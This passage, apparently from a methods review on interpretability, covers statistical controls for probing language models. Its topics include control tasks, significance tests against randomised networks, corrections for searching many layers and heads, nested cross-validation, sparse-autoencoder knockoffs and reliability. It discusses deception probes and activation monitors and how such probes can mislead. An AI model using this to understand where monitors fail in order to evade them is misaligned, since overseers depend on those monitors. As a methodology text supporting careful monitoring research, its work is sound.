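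The large neural probe could memorise almost any assignment of labels to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Judged on accuracy alone, ELMo's second layer seems to have gained almost nothing from training, since its probe scores 0.3 points higher than one on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang argued that the second layer's lower control accuracy shows that words are harder to identify from it, so the probe there must be relying on something other than word identity.

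Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, disagreed with much of this. They argued that a lookup table is the best possible solution to a control task, so probes score higher on selectivity if they are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. More fundamentally, they argued that processing a sentence can't add information about it. If every sentence gets a distinct set of vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does, whether the network is trained or random. Training can change how easily a probe extracts the information, but Pimentel and colleagues conceded that they had no rigorous definition of this ease.

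They proposed comparing a word's vector in context with a vector for the word alone. The gain is the uncertainty about the tag $T$ that remains given the word-only vector $c(R)$, minus what remains given the contextual vector $R$:

$$G = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

In English, uncertainty fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with word-only vectors and to 0.23 with vectors from BERT, an early transformer, so BERT's gain over word-only vectors was 0.16 bits. The gain was positive in only 5 of 11 languages, and the estimate for Turkish was −0.13. A negative gain is impossible in theory, so the errors in fitting the probes were about as large as the effects.

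Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. When Li and colleagues randomised GPT-2's weights, a neural probe's control accuracy dropped from 69.6% to 45.7%. If control accuracy measured only the probe's capacity to memorise, it would not have changed. Hewitt and Liang had found the opposite, that probes memorised most easily from the untrained network. The results may differ because Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors, while Li and colleagues randomised all the weights.

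Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the control task as designed. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) instead shuffles the labels of texts and divides the difference between real and control accuracy by the control accuracy. This ratio is hard to compare across tasks because, when control accuracy is at chance, a perfect probe gets about 1 with two balanced classes and about 9 with ten. Shuffling also removes the fixed link between a word and its tag, so the control no longer measures how well the probe memorises words.

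The closest equivalent of a control task for a deception probe would be to give each scenario a random label, train the probe on some of the answers to each scenario, and test it on the rest. If the probe predicts the random labels well, it can identify individual scenarios, so its accuracy on the real labels is informative only for scenarios left out of training.

### A significance test against random networks

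*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a 2009 brain scan in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs, turns the random baseline into a formal test. It has four steps:

1. Choose a statistic, such as held-out accuracy, and compute it for the trained network.
2. Build $B$ null networks with the same architecture and fresh random weights.
3. Run the whole pipeline on each null network, from extracting activations on the same texts to fitting and scoring the probe.
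4. Count the null networks that do at least as well as the trained one, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{null results} \geq \text{trained result}\}}{B + 1}$$

For example, if the trained network's probe scores 80% and 3 of 100 null networks reach 80%, then p = 4/101, or about 0.04.

The test works because, if the trained network were no different from a random one, its result would be equally likely to hold any rank among the $B + 1$ results. With 100 null networks, the chance that it ranks in the top five would be 5/101, just under 5%. The test is valid for any $B$, but a small $B$ limits how low p can go. The minimum is 0.048 with 20 null networks and 0.0099 with 100. The 1 in the numerator stops the formula from returning p = 0, which no finite number of comparisons could justify.

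The third step is easy to get wrong. If researchers report the best of 12 layers for the trained network, they must also use the best layer from each null network. Otherwise the comparison favours the trained network, because only its score is the highest of 12.

Many papers use a single random network. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for interpretable features in three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters and in one untrained copy of each. The trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84, and the untrained copies between 0.60 and 0.68. The paper attributes the untrained copies' scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive random projection. Chance is unlikely to have produced such large gaps in all three models.

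Comparing a probe with only one randomised network cannot give a p-value below 1/2, and it doesn't show how much randomised networks differ from one another.

### Three experiments

*Dead Salmons* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 null networks and ten-fold cross-validation in each.

The first is sentiment, tested on 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews. The experiment averaged BERT's activations over each sentence and trained a linear probe at every layer to tell positive from negative. All the probes did much better than random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes trained on fully reinitialised copies of BERT. The word-counting formula above suggests that this is because a probe can learn which words are positive even from a random network, and many reviews can be classified with little more than that. The trained network's advantage grew in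 the later layers, however, so a larger sample might have shown a statistically distinguishable difference.

The part-of-speech experiment used a probe trained on individual tokens from 500 sentences of CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of annotated news text. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers of BERT, as earlier work had found. Every layer scored well above the baseline of always guessing the most common tag, but only the middle layers scored significantly better than reinitialised networks, and by much smaller margins.

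The last experiment concerns the claim that language models contain a map of the world. A probe on pythia-160m, a small model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations on their names. The measure was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts. Here the null networks kept the trained token embeddings and had random weights only in the transformer blocks (the attention and MLP layers above the embeddings). The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 at the last layer of the null networks. The trained model's later layers did slightly better than the embeddings and clearly better than the random blocks, by about 25 standard deviations of the null results.

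That last figure is so large mainly because the null networks' scores hardly varied. The trained blocks add only a little to R², and most of the geography that the probe could read was already in the embeddings. The model did learn that geography during training, but a reader who saw only the final layer's R² would wrongly attribute it to the blocks.

### What each null rules out

The choice of null determines what a significant result means:

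| Null | What it keeps | What a better score than the null supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and the texts | The activations have some relation to the labels |
| All weights random | Architecture, texts and labels | Training made the concept easier to read |
| Trained embeddings, random blocks | The above, plus what the model learned about single tokens | The trained blocks made it easier to read |
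| Random rotation of activations | All distances and angles between activations | The result depends on individual entries |
| Partly trained checkpoint | What the model had learned by that point | Later training made it easier to read |

Shuffled labels are the weakest of these comparisons for most claims about a network, but they catch mistakes in the pipeline if the shuffling preserves the structure of the data. For example, the probe in the previous section could recognise which response a token came from. If a researcher shuffles labels among whole responses but still splits tokens at random, that probe will score about 90% on the meaningless labels, which reveals the leak. Shuffling the labels of individual tokens instead lowers the score to 50% and hides the leak.

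A random rotation is not a useful null for an ordinary linear probe. Rotating the activations $h$ by $Q$ also rotates the fitted difference-of-means direction $w$, and $(Qw) \cdot (Qh) = w \cdot h$, so every text gets the same score as before. Every null result therefore ties with the real one, and p = 1. Rotation is the right null for claims about single entries of the activation vector, like those in *The Signs Were Always There*, because it mixes the entries.

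Checkpoints show when a concept becomes readable. But successive checkpoints come from one training run and are not random draws, so the formula for p does not apply to them.

A probe that beats these nulls still needs to be compared with a classifier that uses only the text. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) probed several language models for how they explain people's behaviour. Its probes consistently beat probes trained on shuffled labels, which stayed near chance, but in some models and layers they did not beat a classifier based on weighted word counts.

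These controls rarely require too much compute to be practical. Shuffling labels and rotating activations need no further runs of the model, and random networks need no training. Even for a very large model, running 20 randomised copies on a few thousand texts takes little compute compared with most experiments on it.

### Losing to a random network

A probe that fails to beat a random network may still be reading real information. In the part-of-speech experiment, for example, probes predicted parts of speech well from BERT's early and late layers, so those layers contain plenty of information about them. The comparison with random networks only failed to show that training had made this information easier to read there. Much of the information comes from the identity of the words, which random layers also pass on.

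A tie can also mean that the task is too easy. Hewitt and Liang's untrained network scored 96.3% on part-of-speech tagging, which left the trained layers almost no room to do better. Harder examples, or less training data for the probe, might have revealed a difference.

The comparison is evidence about whether the model computes the concept, and a monitor for cyberattack requests doesn't need the model to do that. But if the monitor's probe does no better than one trained on a random network, its developers should ask why they need activations at all. A word-based classifier would probably do as well, and both the probe and the classifier would be likely to fail once attackers changed their vocabulary.

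### Better probes without new information

To show that a model's internal signals contain something its outputs do not, researchers usually train one probe on the outputs and another on the outputs plus the internal signal, then check whether the second does better. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, show that this comparison can be badly misleading, because the second probe can do better without gaining any new information.

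A small example shows that the problem remains even with unlimited data. Let the output $O$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the internal signal be $R = O^2$. The model is correct half the time when $O = 0$ and 73% of the time otherwise. $O$ determines $R$, so $R$ adds no information. But the prediction of a logistic probe on $O$ can only rise or fall steadily from −1 to 1, and by symmetry its best prediction is 65% for every input. A probe given both $O$ and $R$ predicts the right probability every time, and its average cross-entropy is lower by 0.026.

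To measure how often this kind of mistake happens, Liang and colleagues built a test with a known answer. For each image, they recorded the outputs of six image classifiers and their "routing", meaning internal signals about how each network distributes its computation. They kept these pairs but replaced the labels for whether the classifier was right. They drew the new labels at random, with a probability that depended only on the classifier's confidence, so routing could not carry any information about them beyond what the confidence already gave.

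A small neural probe nevertheless showed a significant gain from routing in 308 of 600 evaluations, while a linear probe showed none. Shuffling the routing signals between images did not solve the problem, although many researchers would consider it a sufficient control. Across a wider set of 1,920 evaluations, the neural probe still did significantly better with real routing than with shuffled routing 308 times.

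The cause was a default setting that stopped training when accuracy on a validation set stopped improving, although the comparison scored the probes on the quality of their probabilities. Accuracy can level off long before the probabilities are good. On average, this rule chose epoch 18 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) for the probe with outputs only, when the best probabilities came at epoch 56. For the probe with routing, the figures were 37 and 42. The baseline was therefore badly undertrained, which made routing appear to help. When Liang and colleagues chose the epoch by the quality of the probabilities, false gains fell from 50 of 120 to none. In a second implementation, even random noise had appeared to improve the probe in 80 of 120 cases, and the same change eliminated those gains too.

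Correcting the comparison to fix its false positives left it with little ability to detect weak signals. It missed a weak planted signal in all 20 attempts in each of two settings. A conditional permutation test detected the signal in 11 of 20 attempts in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other. This test reassigns routing signals mostly between images with compatible outputs, which preserves the relation between routing and outputs. It refits the probe after each reassignment and computes p with the same formula as in *Dead Salmons*. On the artificial labels, it gave a false positive in 59 of 3,840 evaluations.

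With the real labels, the conditional test found repeated evidence of extra information in 5 of 22 groups of models, but none of the five passed a stricter check against random noise features. The experiments were on image classifiers, but the problem of an undertrained baseline is not specific to images. Anyone who claims that a language model's activations reveal more than its text should check that the text-only classifier was fitted as well as the one using activations.

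### Explanations that fit equally well

Even if a probe beats every null on plenty of data, a different explanation may fit exactly as well. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable, and *Dead Salmons* argues that non-identifiability is a deeper problem for interpretability than false positives.

The paper describes an explanation as a simplified model that should answer a chosen set of questions about the network. Its error is

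$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[D\big(q(\text{network}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

where $q$ is a question drawn from the set, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ gives, and $D$ measures how far that answer is from the network's. For a probe, the questions are "what is the label for this activation?" and the error is the rate of misclassification. More data gives a more precise estimate of $L$. If two explanations have the same true error, a more precise estimate only confirms the tie.

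The toy network in the first section would have had this problem without its eight answers at (4, 0) and (0, 4). Ten thousand more answers at the other two points would not have shown which number mattered.

Causal experiments can have the same problem. *Dead Salmons* gives an example in which a network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. If a researcher sets either node to 0, the output still equals $X$, so the other node seems to explain everything. The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one does not settle the matter. Setting a node to 1 does. For example, if $A$ is set to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input, but the explanation that mentions only $B$ predicts 0 when $X$ is 0. Only the explanation with both nodes predicts every output correctly.

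Until someone finds such an experiment, *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, not just the one the method returned. The intervention to try is obvious in this example, but in a large network, where backup routes may operate only in some contexts, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish these explanations.

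## Searching many layers and attention heads

For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person must be feeling. They tested each voxel (a small cube of the image) separately. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels were more active during the photographs than during rest, and several of them formed a cluster inside the brain cavity.

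About eight voxels should pass that threshold by chance. Neighbouring voxels are correlated, partly because the software smooths the image, so false positives tend to form clumps that look like a brain region. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel was significant, even at a threshold of 0.25. Every major analysis package offered such corrections, but many researchers did not use them. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 74% of 2008 papers in *NeuroImage* and 60% in *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience* used them, compared with 21% of posters at one conference session.

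Even with these corrections, researchers can make a related error, which is to select the voxels with the strongest effect and then measure the effect in those voxels with the same data. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, called this often-made error "double dipping" and found it in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They demonstrated the problem by selecting voxels with all the data from a real experiment, and only then splitting the data into training and test halves. A classifier appeared to identify both the kind of object people were looking at and the task they were doing with over 90% accuracy, but the same analysis gave equivalent results on random numbers. When they selected voxels without using the test half, accuracy fell to chance on the random numbers and, in the real data, for the task.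 Accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% but remained significant.

*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) found the same error in 28 of 53 studies that correlated brain activity with personality or emotion. In a simulation with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels of pure noise, keeping only the voxels that correlated with a made-up personality score at p < 0.01 guaranteed correlations of roughly 0.7 or more. *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* (Nichols and Poline, 2009) called the criticism overstated and said that its valid points were already familiar to the field. Researchers may have known these points, but about half the surveyed studies still made the error.

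Probe researchers can easily make both mistakes, because a language model has many layers and attention heads and a linear probe takes seconds to fit.

### The arithmetic for 1,024 heads

LLaMA-7B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. If none of them carries any information about deception and a researcher tests a probe on each one at p < 0.05, there will be about 51 false positives on average (1,024 × 0.05). A diagram showing 51 "deception heads" scattered over the network would therefore be expected from chance alone.

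The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 1,024 = 0.000049. The probability that at least one of $m$ useless heads has a p-value below $0.05/m$ is at most $m \times 0.05/m = 0.05$, no matter how the heads are correlated. Statisticians call this probability of one or more false positives the family-wise error rate.

Permutation tests need many permutations to reach such a low threshold. With $B$ permutations, the Monte Carlo p-value from the previous section cannot go below $1/(B+1)$, so each head needs at least 20,479 permutations for any result to pass. Testing all 1,024 heads would take about 21 million probe fits.

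The count of tests should include everything the researcher tried. For example, 32 layers, three ways of combining tokens and two kinds of probe make 192 tests, even if the paper shows only one. Bennett and colleagues complained that some researchers chose which comparisons to correct based on how each had turned out.

### Methods of correction

Ten heads might have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.021, 0.024, 0.041, 0.20, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90. Six are below 0.05, but only two are below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005.

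Holm's method also limits the family-wise error rate to 5%, and never keeps fewer heads than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Here 0.006 passes, because 0.05/8 is 0.00625, but 0.021 fails against 0.0071, so Holm keeps three heads. To see why the error rate stays within 5%, suppose $m_0$ of the $m$ heads are useless. At most $m - m_0$ heads can pass before the first useless one is tested, so its threshold is no higher than $0.05/m_0$. By the Bonferroni argument, the chance that any of the $m_0$ useless heads has a p-value that low is at most 5%.

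Holm is well suited to a short list of planned claims. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) compared 12 methods for finding the heads that a vision-language model uses to attend to an image. They blocked each method's set of 100 heads from attending to the image and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from blocking random sets in the same layers. With 20 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Holm multiplies the smallest of 12 p-values by 12, which gives 0.57, so no head set could have passed, however large its effect. For two of the 12 methods, they drew 250 random sets. Blocking either method's heads reduced accuracy more than blocking any of the 250 random sets, and both methods had a Holm-adjusted p-value of 0.048.

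These effects were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random sets, but the p-value was 0.048 because 250 random sets could not produce a lower one. Some of the other head sets also beat all 20 of their random sets, and might have passed with more random sets. Running $m$ tests at the 5% level requires at least $m/0.05 - 1$ permutations or random sets, which is 239 for 12 tests. *Refit the Probe* (2026) ran 8 main tests against 500 random baselines each, well above this minimum, so the smallest adjusted p-value it could have obtained was 0.016.

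When the aim is a list of candidates for further study, avoiding every false positive is usually too strict. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false findings among those it keeps. It sorts the p-values and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the tolerated share, and then keeps the first $k$ heads. If the threshold is $t$, about $m \times t$ useless heads at most should pass it. If $k$ heads pass in total, then the estimated false share is $mt/k$, and the method takes the longest list for which this stays below $q$. In the example with $q = 0.05$, the fifth p-value, 0.024, is below 5 × 0.005 = 0.025, so the method keeps five heads. One of them is the fourth, although its p-value of 0.021 exceeds its own limit of 0.020.

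*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used this kind of correction to find heads that attend to the word that settles the meaning of an ambiguous noun. It tested every head at every saved checkpoint of training, and 11 heads remained in a model with 410 million parameters. The correction also needs fewer permutations when many heads carry a signal. If 100 of 1,024 heads tie at the lowest possible p-value, 204 permutations are enough.

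The 5% is an average over many studies, and a single list may contain a larger share of false findings. When tests are correlated, false discoveries also tend to come together, so most studies have few and an occasional one has many. The proof of the method covers independent tests and some forms of positive correlation. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version covers any dependence at all, by dividing the limits by

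$$c(m) = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}$$

which is 2.9 for ten tests and 7.5 for 1,024. This costs a lot of power. In the example it keeps only one head, fewer than Bonferroni does.

### The maximum-statistic test

For a claim about the best layer or head, a permutation test can take the correlations into account directly:

1. Score the probe at every layer with the real labels.
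2. Shuffle the labels once, and refit the probe at every layer with the same shuffled labels.
3. Record only the highest score at any layer.
4. Repeat $B$ times, and compare each real score $s_\ell$ with these maxima:

$$p_\ell = \frac{1 + \#\{b : \max_j s_j^{(b)} \geq s_\ell\}}{B+1}$$

These p-values are already corrected for the size of the search. A search produces a false positive exactly when the highest score from a useless layer or head crosses the threshold, and the maxima show how often that happens. The test therefore controls the family-wise error rate, and 999 permutations can give a corrected p-value of 0.001 whether there are 32 layers or 1,024 heads. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used the same principle to set a threshold in one example, where they simulated 1,000 brain scans with no effect and recorded the size of the largest cluster in each.

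Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so their probes tend to make the same mistakes. Searching 32 layers therefore gives fewer than 32 independent chances of a lucky score. With 200 test items and 32 independent layers, the best layer needs an accuracy of about 60% to be significant. If the scores of every two layers correlate at 0.9, about 58% is enough, but a Bonferroni correction would still require 60%.

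The scores have to be comparable across layers. If one layer's scores vary much more under shuffling than the other layers' scores, that layer will supply most of the maxima and make the test too strict for the others. Dividing each score by its standard deviation under shuffling fixes this. The shuffling also has to keep related items together, as in the previous section.

Refitting thousands of probes sounds expensive, but there is a shortcut for linear probes that minimise squared error. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model saw a benchmark during training, notes that the held-out predictions of such a probe at layer $\ell$ are a fixed matrix times the labels:

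$$\hat{y}_\ell = \Pi_\ell\, y$$

The matrix does not depend on the labels, so each permutation needs only one multiplication per layer. With 1,000 texts per set, 24 layers and 1,000 permutations, the computation takes seconds on a laptop. This shortcut does not work for logistic regression.

The choice of method depends mostly on the claim:

| Method | What it limits | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
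| No correction | The false positive rate of one test | One layer or head, named in advance |
| Holm | The chance of any false positive | A short list of planned claims |
| Maximum statistic | The chance of any false positive | A claim about the best of many correlated layers or heads |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | The expected share of false findings | A list of candidates for further tests |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | The expected share of false findings | The same, if tests may be negatively correlated |

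### Why the best layer looks too good

None of these methods corrects the accuracy itself. Suppose that 32 layers contain no information, their scores are independent, and the researcher scores a probe from each on 200 balanced items. Each accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/200}$, or 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 32 normal draws is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer will look about 57% accurate:

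$$0.50 + 2.07 \times 0.035 = 0.57$$

If only one layer were tested, a score of 115 out of 200 would have p = 0.02. With 32 uninformative layers, the chance that at least one scores 115 or higher is nearly a half.

The best of 1,024 independent heads would look about 61% accurate. Correlation between layers and more data both reduce the bias. With 2,000 items, the best of the 32 layers would average only 52%. The bias also occurs when the signal is real. If all 32 layers had a true accuracy of 70%, the best would score about 77% on 200 items, and a researcher might wrongly report that the concept "peaks" at that layer.

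Strictly correcting for multiple comparisons during selection does not prevent this. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They selected voxels by comparing A with D, at a family-wise error rate of 5%, and then compared A with B in the selected voxels. At the 5% level, this second test found a false difference between A and B in 20 of 100 simulations, because voxels whose noise happened to raise their response to A were more likely to be selected.

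Probe researchers have ranked heads in this way for years. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), an early method for making a model's answers more truthful, trained a probe on each head of LLaMA-7B and steered the model at the heads with the most accurate probes. The best single head reached 83.3%. Luck cannot explain this score, because the best of 1,024 useless heads would reach it only if the test set had about two dozen questions. But because it is the highest of 1,024 scores, it is probably a little too high unless fresh questions confirmed it. A single probe on all the heads together, which required no such selection, reached 84.4%. Steering at every head worked less well than steering at the top-ranked ones, so the ranking was useful even if its exact order was partly luck.

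*Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) replaced the linear probes used to rank heads with small neural networks. More accurate probes may improve the ranking, but the top score is still the highest of many heads' scores, so it needs to be checked on new data.

### Choosing the layer on separate data

The standard remedy is to choose the layer on one set of data, usually called the validation set, and score it on another. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured how much this changes results in models of electrical recordings from the scalp. They probed six models at every internal stage on three datasets, with both pretrained and random weights, which makes 36 combinations. For each, they calculated the selection penalty

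$$\pi = \max_s M_s^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat{s}}^{\text{test}}$$

where $M_s^{\text{test}}$ is the test score at stage $s$ and $\hat{s}$ is the stage that scored best on the validation data. Choosing the stage on the test data raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191.

Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data also changed some conclusions. In 9 of the 36 combinations, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the output layer when chosen on test data, but did worse than the output layer when chosen on validation data. For one model on recordings from Alzheimer's patients and healthy people, an advantage of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139. In 11 combinations, the intermediate layer kept a real advantage.

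The penalty isn't purely a measure of inflated scores. It can never be negative, since no stage can beat the maximum, and it also grows when noisy validation data lead to a layer that really is worse. The Alzheimer's dataset had only four test subjects, so both kinds of noise were probably large. Near-ties make the choice itself unstable. In two runs of one model on that dataset, the apparent benefit of pretraining was 0.011 and 0.104, because nearly equal validation scores led to different stages. (The peak layer of evaluation-awareness probes is also unstable, as the next section describes.)

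A single validation set wastes data when examples are scarce. Nested cross-validation uses every example for testing while keeping the choice of layer separate:

1. Divide the examples into five parts, with related examples in the same part.
2. Set one part aside. Within the other four, run an ordinary cross-validation at every layer and choose the layer with the best average score.
3. Refit the probe at that layer on all four parts, and score it on the part set aside.
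4. Do the same for each of the other parts, and average the five scores.

With 32 layers and four inner parts, this takes 645 probe fits, which require little computation once the activations are on disk. The average across rounds estimates how well the whole procedure performs, including the choice of layer. Because different rounds may choose different layers, the average is not the accuracy of any particular layer. Choices of token position, probe type and regularisation belong in the inner loop too.

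*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) chose the layer using an inner split of the training examples and compared the probe's accuracy with a shuffled-label baseline. The probe predicted which of 20 languages a passage was in from activations at the end of a question about the passage. Its accuracy ranged from 57.5%, when the question had nothing to do with the language, to 80.8%, when the question asked for the language. Chance is nominally 5%, but the same procedure with shuffled labels reached 9%. The 9% figure is the fairer baseline, and the probe's accuracy was still at least 6.4 times as high.

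Researchers can avoid the search by choosing a single quantity in advance. *Excess Separability* tests one preregistered contrast, so it needs no correction across layers. But a badly chosen contrast may miss a signal that a search would have found.

### Matched random heads on held-out data

To support a claim about particular heads, a researcher needs separate data and a comparison with an arbitrary set of heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, used both controls on GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The task was to complete a repeated sequence of four words: after "w1 w2 w3 w4. w1 w2 w3", the model should produce "w4". Huang removed each head in turn and measured how much the log-probability of the correct word fell.

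Huang used 100 of 200 sequences to choose the five heads with the largest effects and the other 100 to test them. On the test sequences, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.353 to 0.474. Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, for which the average drop was 0.029. For another 1,000 random sets, with the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen five, the average drop was 0.051. Matching the layers mattered because three of the five chosen heads were in the first layer, where removing any head might do more damage. No random set of either kind had as large an average drop as the chosen five, so p = 1/1,001 for both comparisons.

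The held-out half was essential because the top five heads have, by definition, the largest average effect of any five on the discovery half. They would beat every random set there even if all the differences between heads were noise. On new data, they beat random sets only if the ranking is at least partly reproducible. Here the ranking was almost perfectly reproducible, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between the two halves. But beating random sets on held-out data is a fairly low bar, since some heads in any network will reliably matter more than others.

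To test whether these heads matter for copying in particular, Huang measured the difference between their effect on copying and their effect on an arithmetic task. The difference was 0.139, with p = 0.078 against random sets of heads. A larger rerun with 500 sequences, committed to in advance, gave 0.056 and p = 0.274. A researcher who had stopped after the main comparison would have reported p = 0.001 and might well have called these "copying heads". In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the chosen heads passed this test with p = 0.001.

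Huang also found an error that no statistical correction would have revealed. The original code zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed the heads together, so it did not remove any single head. The effects it measured had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and none of its top five heads were in the correct top five. The corrected experiment ran in 199 seconds on an ordinary computer.

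### Knockoffs for sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. The set often contains tens of thousands of features, many of them correlated, so a feature may predict a label only through its correlation with another feature. Testing each feature separately cannot show which features these are.

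Model-X knockoffs are a method for doing so. For every feature $X_j$, the researcher generates a synthetic decoy $\tilde{X}_j$ that has the same correlations with the other features but is created without reference to the labels. A single model is then fitted to features and decoys together, and the statistic for each feature is the difference between the sizes of the two weights:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

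If a feature adds nothing to what the others reveal about the label, it is interchangeable with its decoy, and $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features below $-t$ therefore estimates how many useless ones are above $t$. The method keeps every feature above the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \leq -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \geq t\}} \leq q$$

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to film-review sentiment in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Enkhbayar took the 512 features with the highest average activation from an autoencoder with 32,768 features, and computed their values on 4,096 sentences. At $q = 0.1$ the method kept 129 features, with a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features were below −0.158, far fewer than the 129 kept.

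The guarantee depends on the decoys matching the joint distribution of the real features. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, but autoencoder features are exactly zero most of the time. One of the ten highest-ranked features was active on only 5% of sentences, a pattern that normal decoys can't reproduce. The actual false discovery rate may therefore differ from 10%. The difference could be measured by testing the method on made-up labels that depend on a known subset of the features. This version of the method also needs more sentences than features to estimate the correlations, so Enkhbayar left out 32,256 features before the test. This step is most likely to remove rare features, which may be the ones that matter for something like deception.

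Some of the paper's conclusions go further than the method allows. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. But a feature can also miss the threshold because the test lacked power, or because another feature carries the same information. As evidence that the two groups are clearly separated, Enkhbayar cites a ratio of 5.40 between the average statistic of the kept features and the average absolute statistic of the rest. However, he calculated this ratio from the same statistics he used to choose which features to keep, so even normally distributed noise, split at its top quarter, would give a ratio of about 2.0.

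### When effect size has to decide

Correcting for multiple comparisons protects against noise, but a large dataset may leave little noise. On 100,000 independent items, even a head with 51% accuracy easily passes the Bonferroni threshold for 1,024 heads. Researchers then have to compare effect sizes.

Mazaheri made such a comparison by measuring how much heads' attention to a passage changed when the question required knowing the passage's language. The median change in the layer that seemed to gather the information was 1.90 times as large as in three other layers, but the largest change was only 1.16 times as large. The layer differs from the others, though not by enough to rule out their involvement.

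In *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026) selected heads by effect size as well as statistical significance. During training, they measured how concentrated each head's attention was on particular frames in a video-generating model, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the four main runs, with 448 or 588 heads each, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure alone kept between 226 and 496 heads. Also requiring a rise of more than 0.1 left between 16 and 75. They settled on this rule using one size of model and applied it unchanged to a larger one, so the 0.1 threshold was not tuned to the larger model's results.

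A cut-off of this kind is still somewhat arbitrary. Two runs of the larger model that differed only in their random seed kept 75 and 26 heads, because many heads had effects close to the cut-off of 0.1. Reporting every head's effect with an interval makes the results depend less on the cut-off.

Correction for multiple tests also doesn't account for how the results depend on the experiment's design. In another experiment, Mazaheri replaced some of the model's activations on one text with activations from another text, the donor. Mazaheri tested 42 components with four different random pairings of texts and donors. After Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 21, 19, 15 and 23 components were significant, and only 14 were significant in all four pairings. Most of the components that were significant in only some pairings were individual heads with very small effects.

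## Whether the result repeats when prompts, items and code change

Mazaheri's list of significant components depended on an arbitrary choice in the experiment's design. Psychologists have the same problem with exams and questionnaires, where a person's score depends partly on which questions the examiner happened to pick. Their theory of reliability, which began with Charles Spearman in 1904, applies to probes with few changes.

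### True scores and errors

Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus an error, $x = \tau + \varepsilon$. The true score is the average that a person would get over endless repetitions of the same measurement. Reliability is the share of the variance between people that comes from their true scores:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_\tau}{\sigma^2_\tau + \sigma^2_\varepsilon}$$

Nobody can observe a true score, so researchers estimate reliability by measuring more than once. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between two sittings of the same test. Split-half reliability is the correlation between two halves of one test, and it needs an adjustment because half a test is less reliable than a whole one. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a test that is $n$ times as long:

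$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho_1}{1+(n-1)\rho_1}$$

By the Spearman–Brown formula, a test whose two halves correlate at 0.6 has a reliability of 0.75. Textbooks usually derive the formula for interchangeable items, but Ellis and Sijtsma (2024), in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, prove that for long tests it is enough to draw the items at random from a large pool. Ten prompts written in one researcher's style are at best a random sample of prompts in that style.

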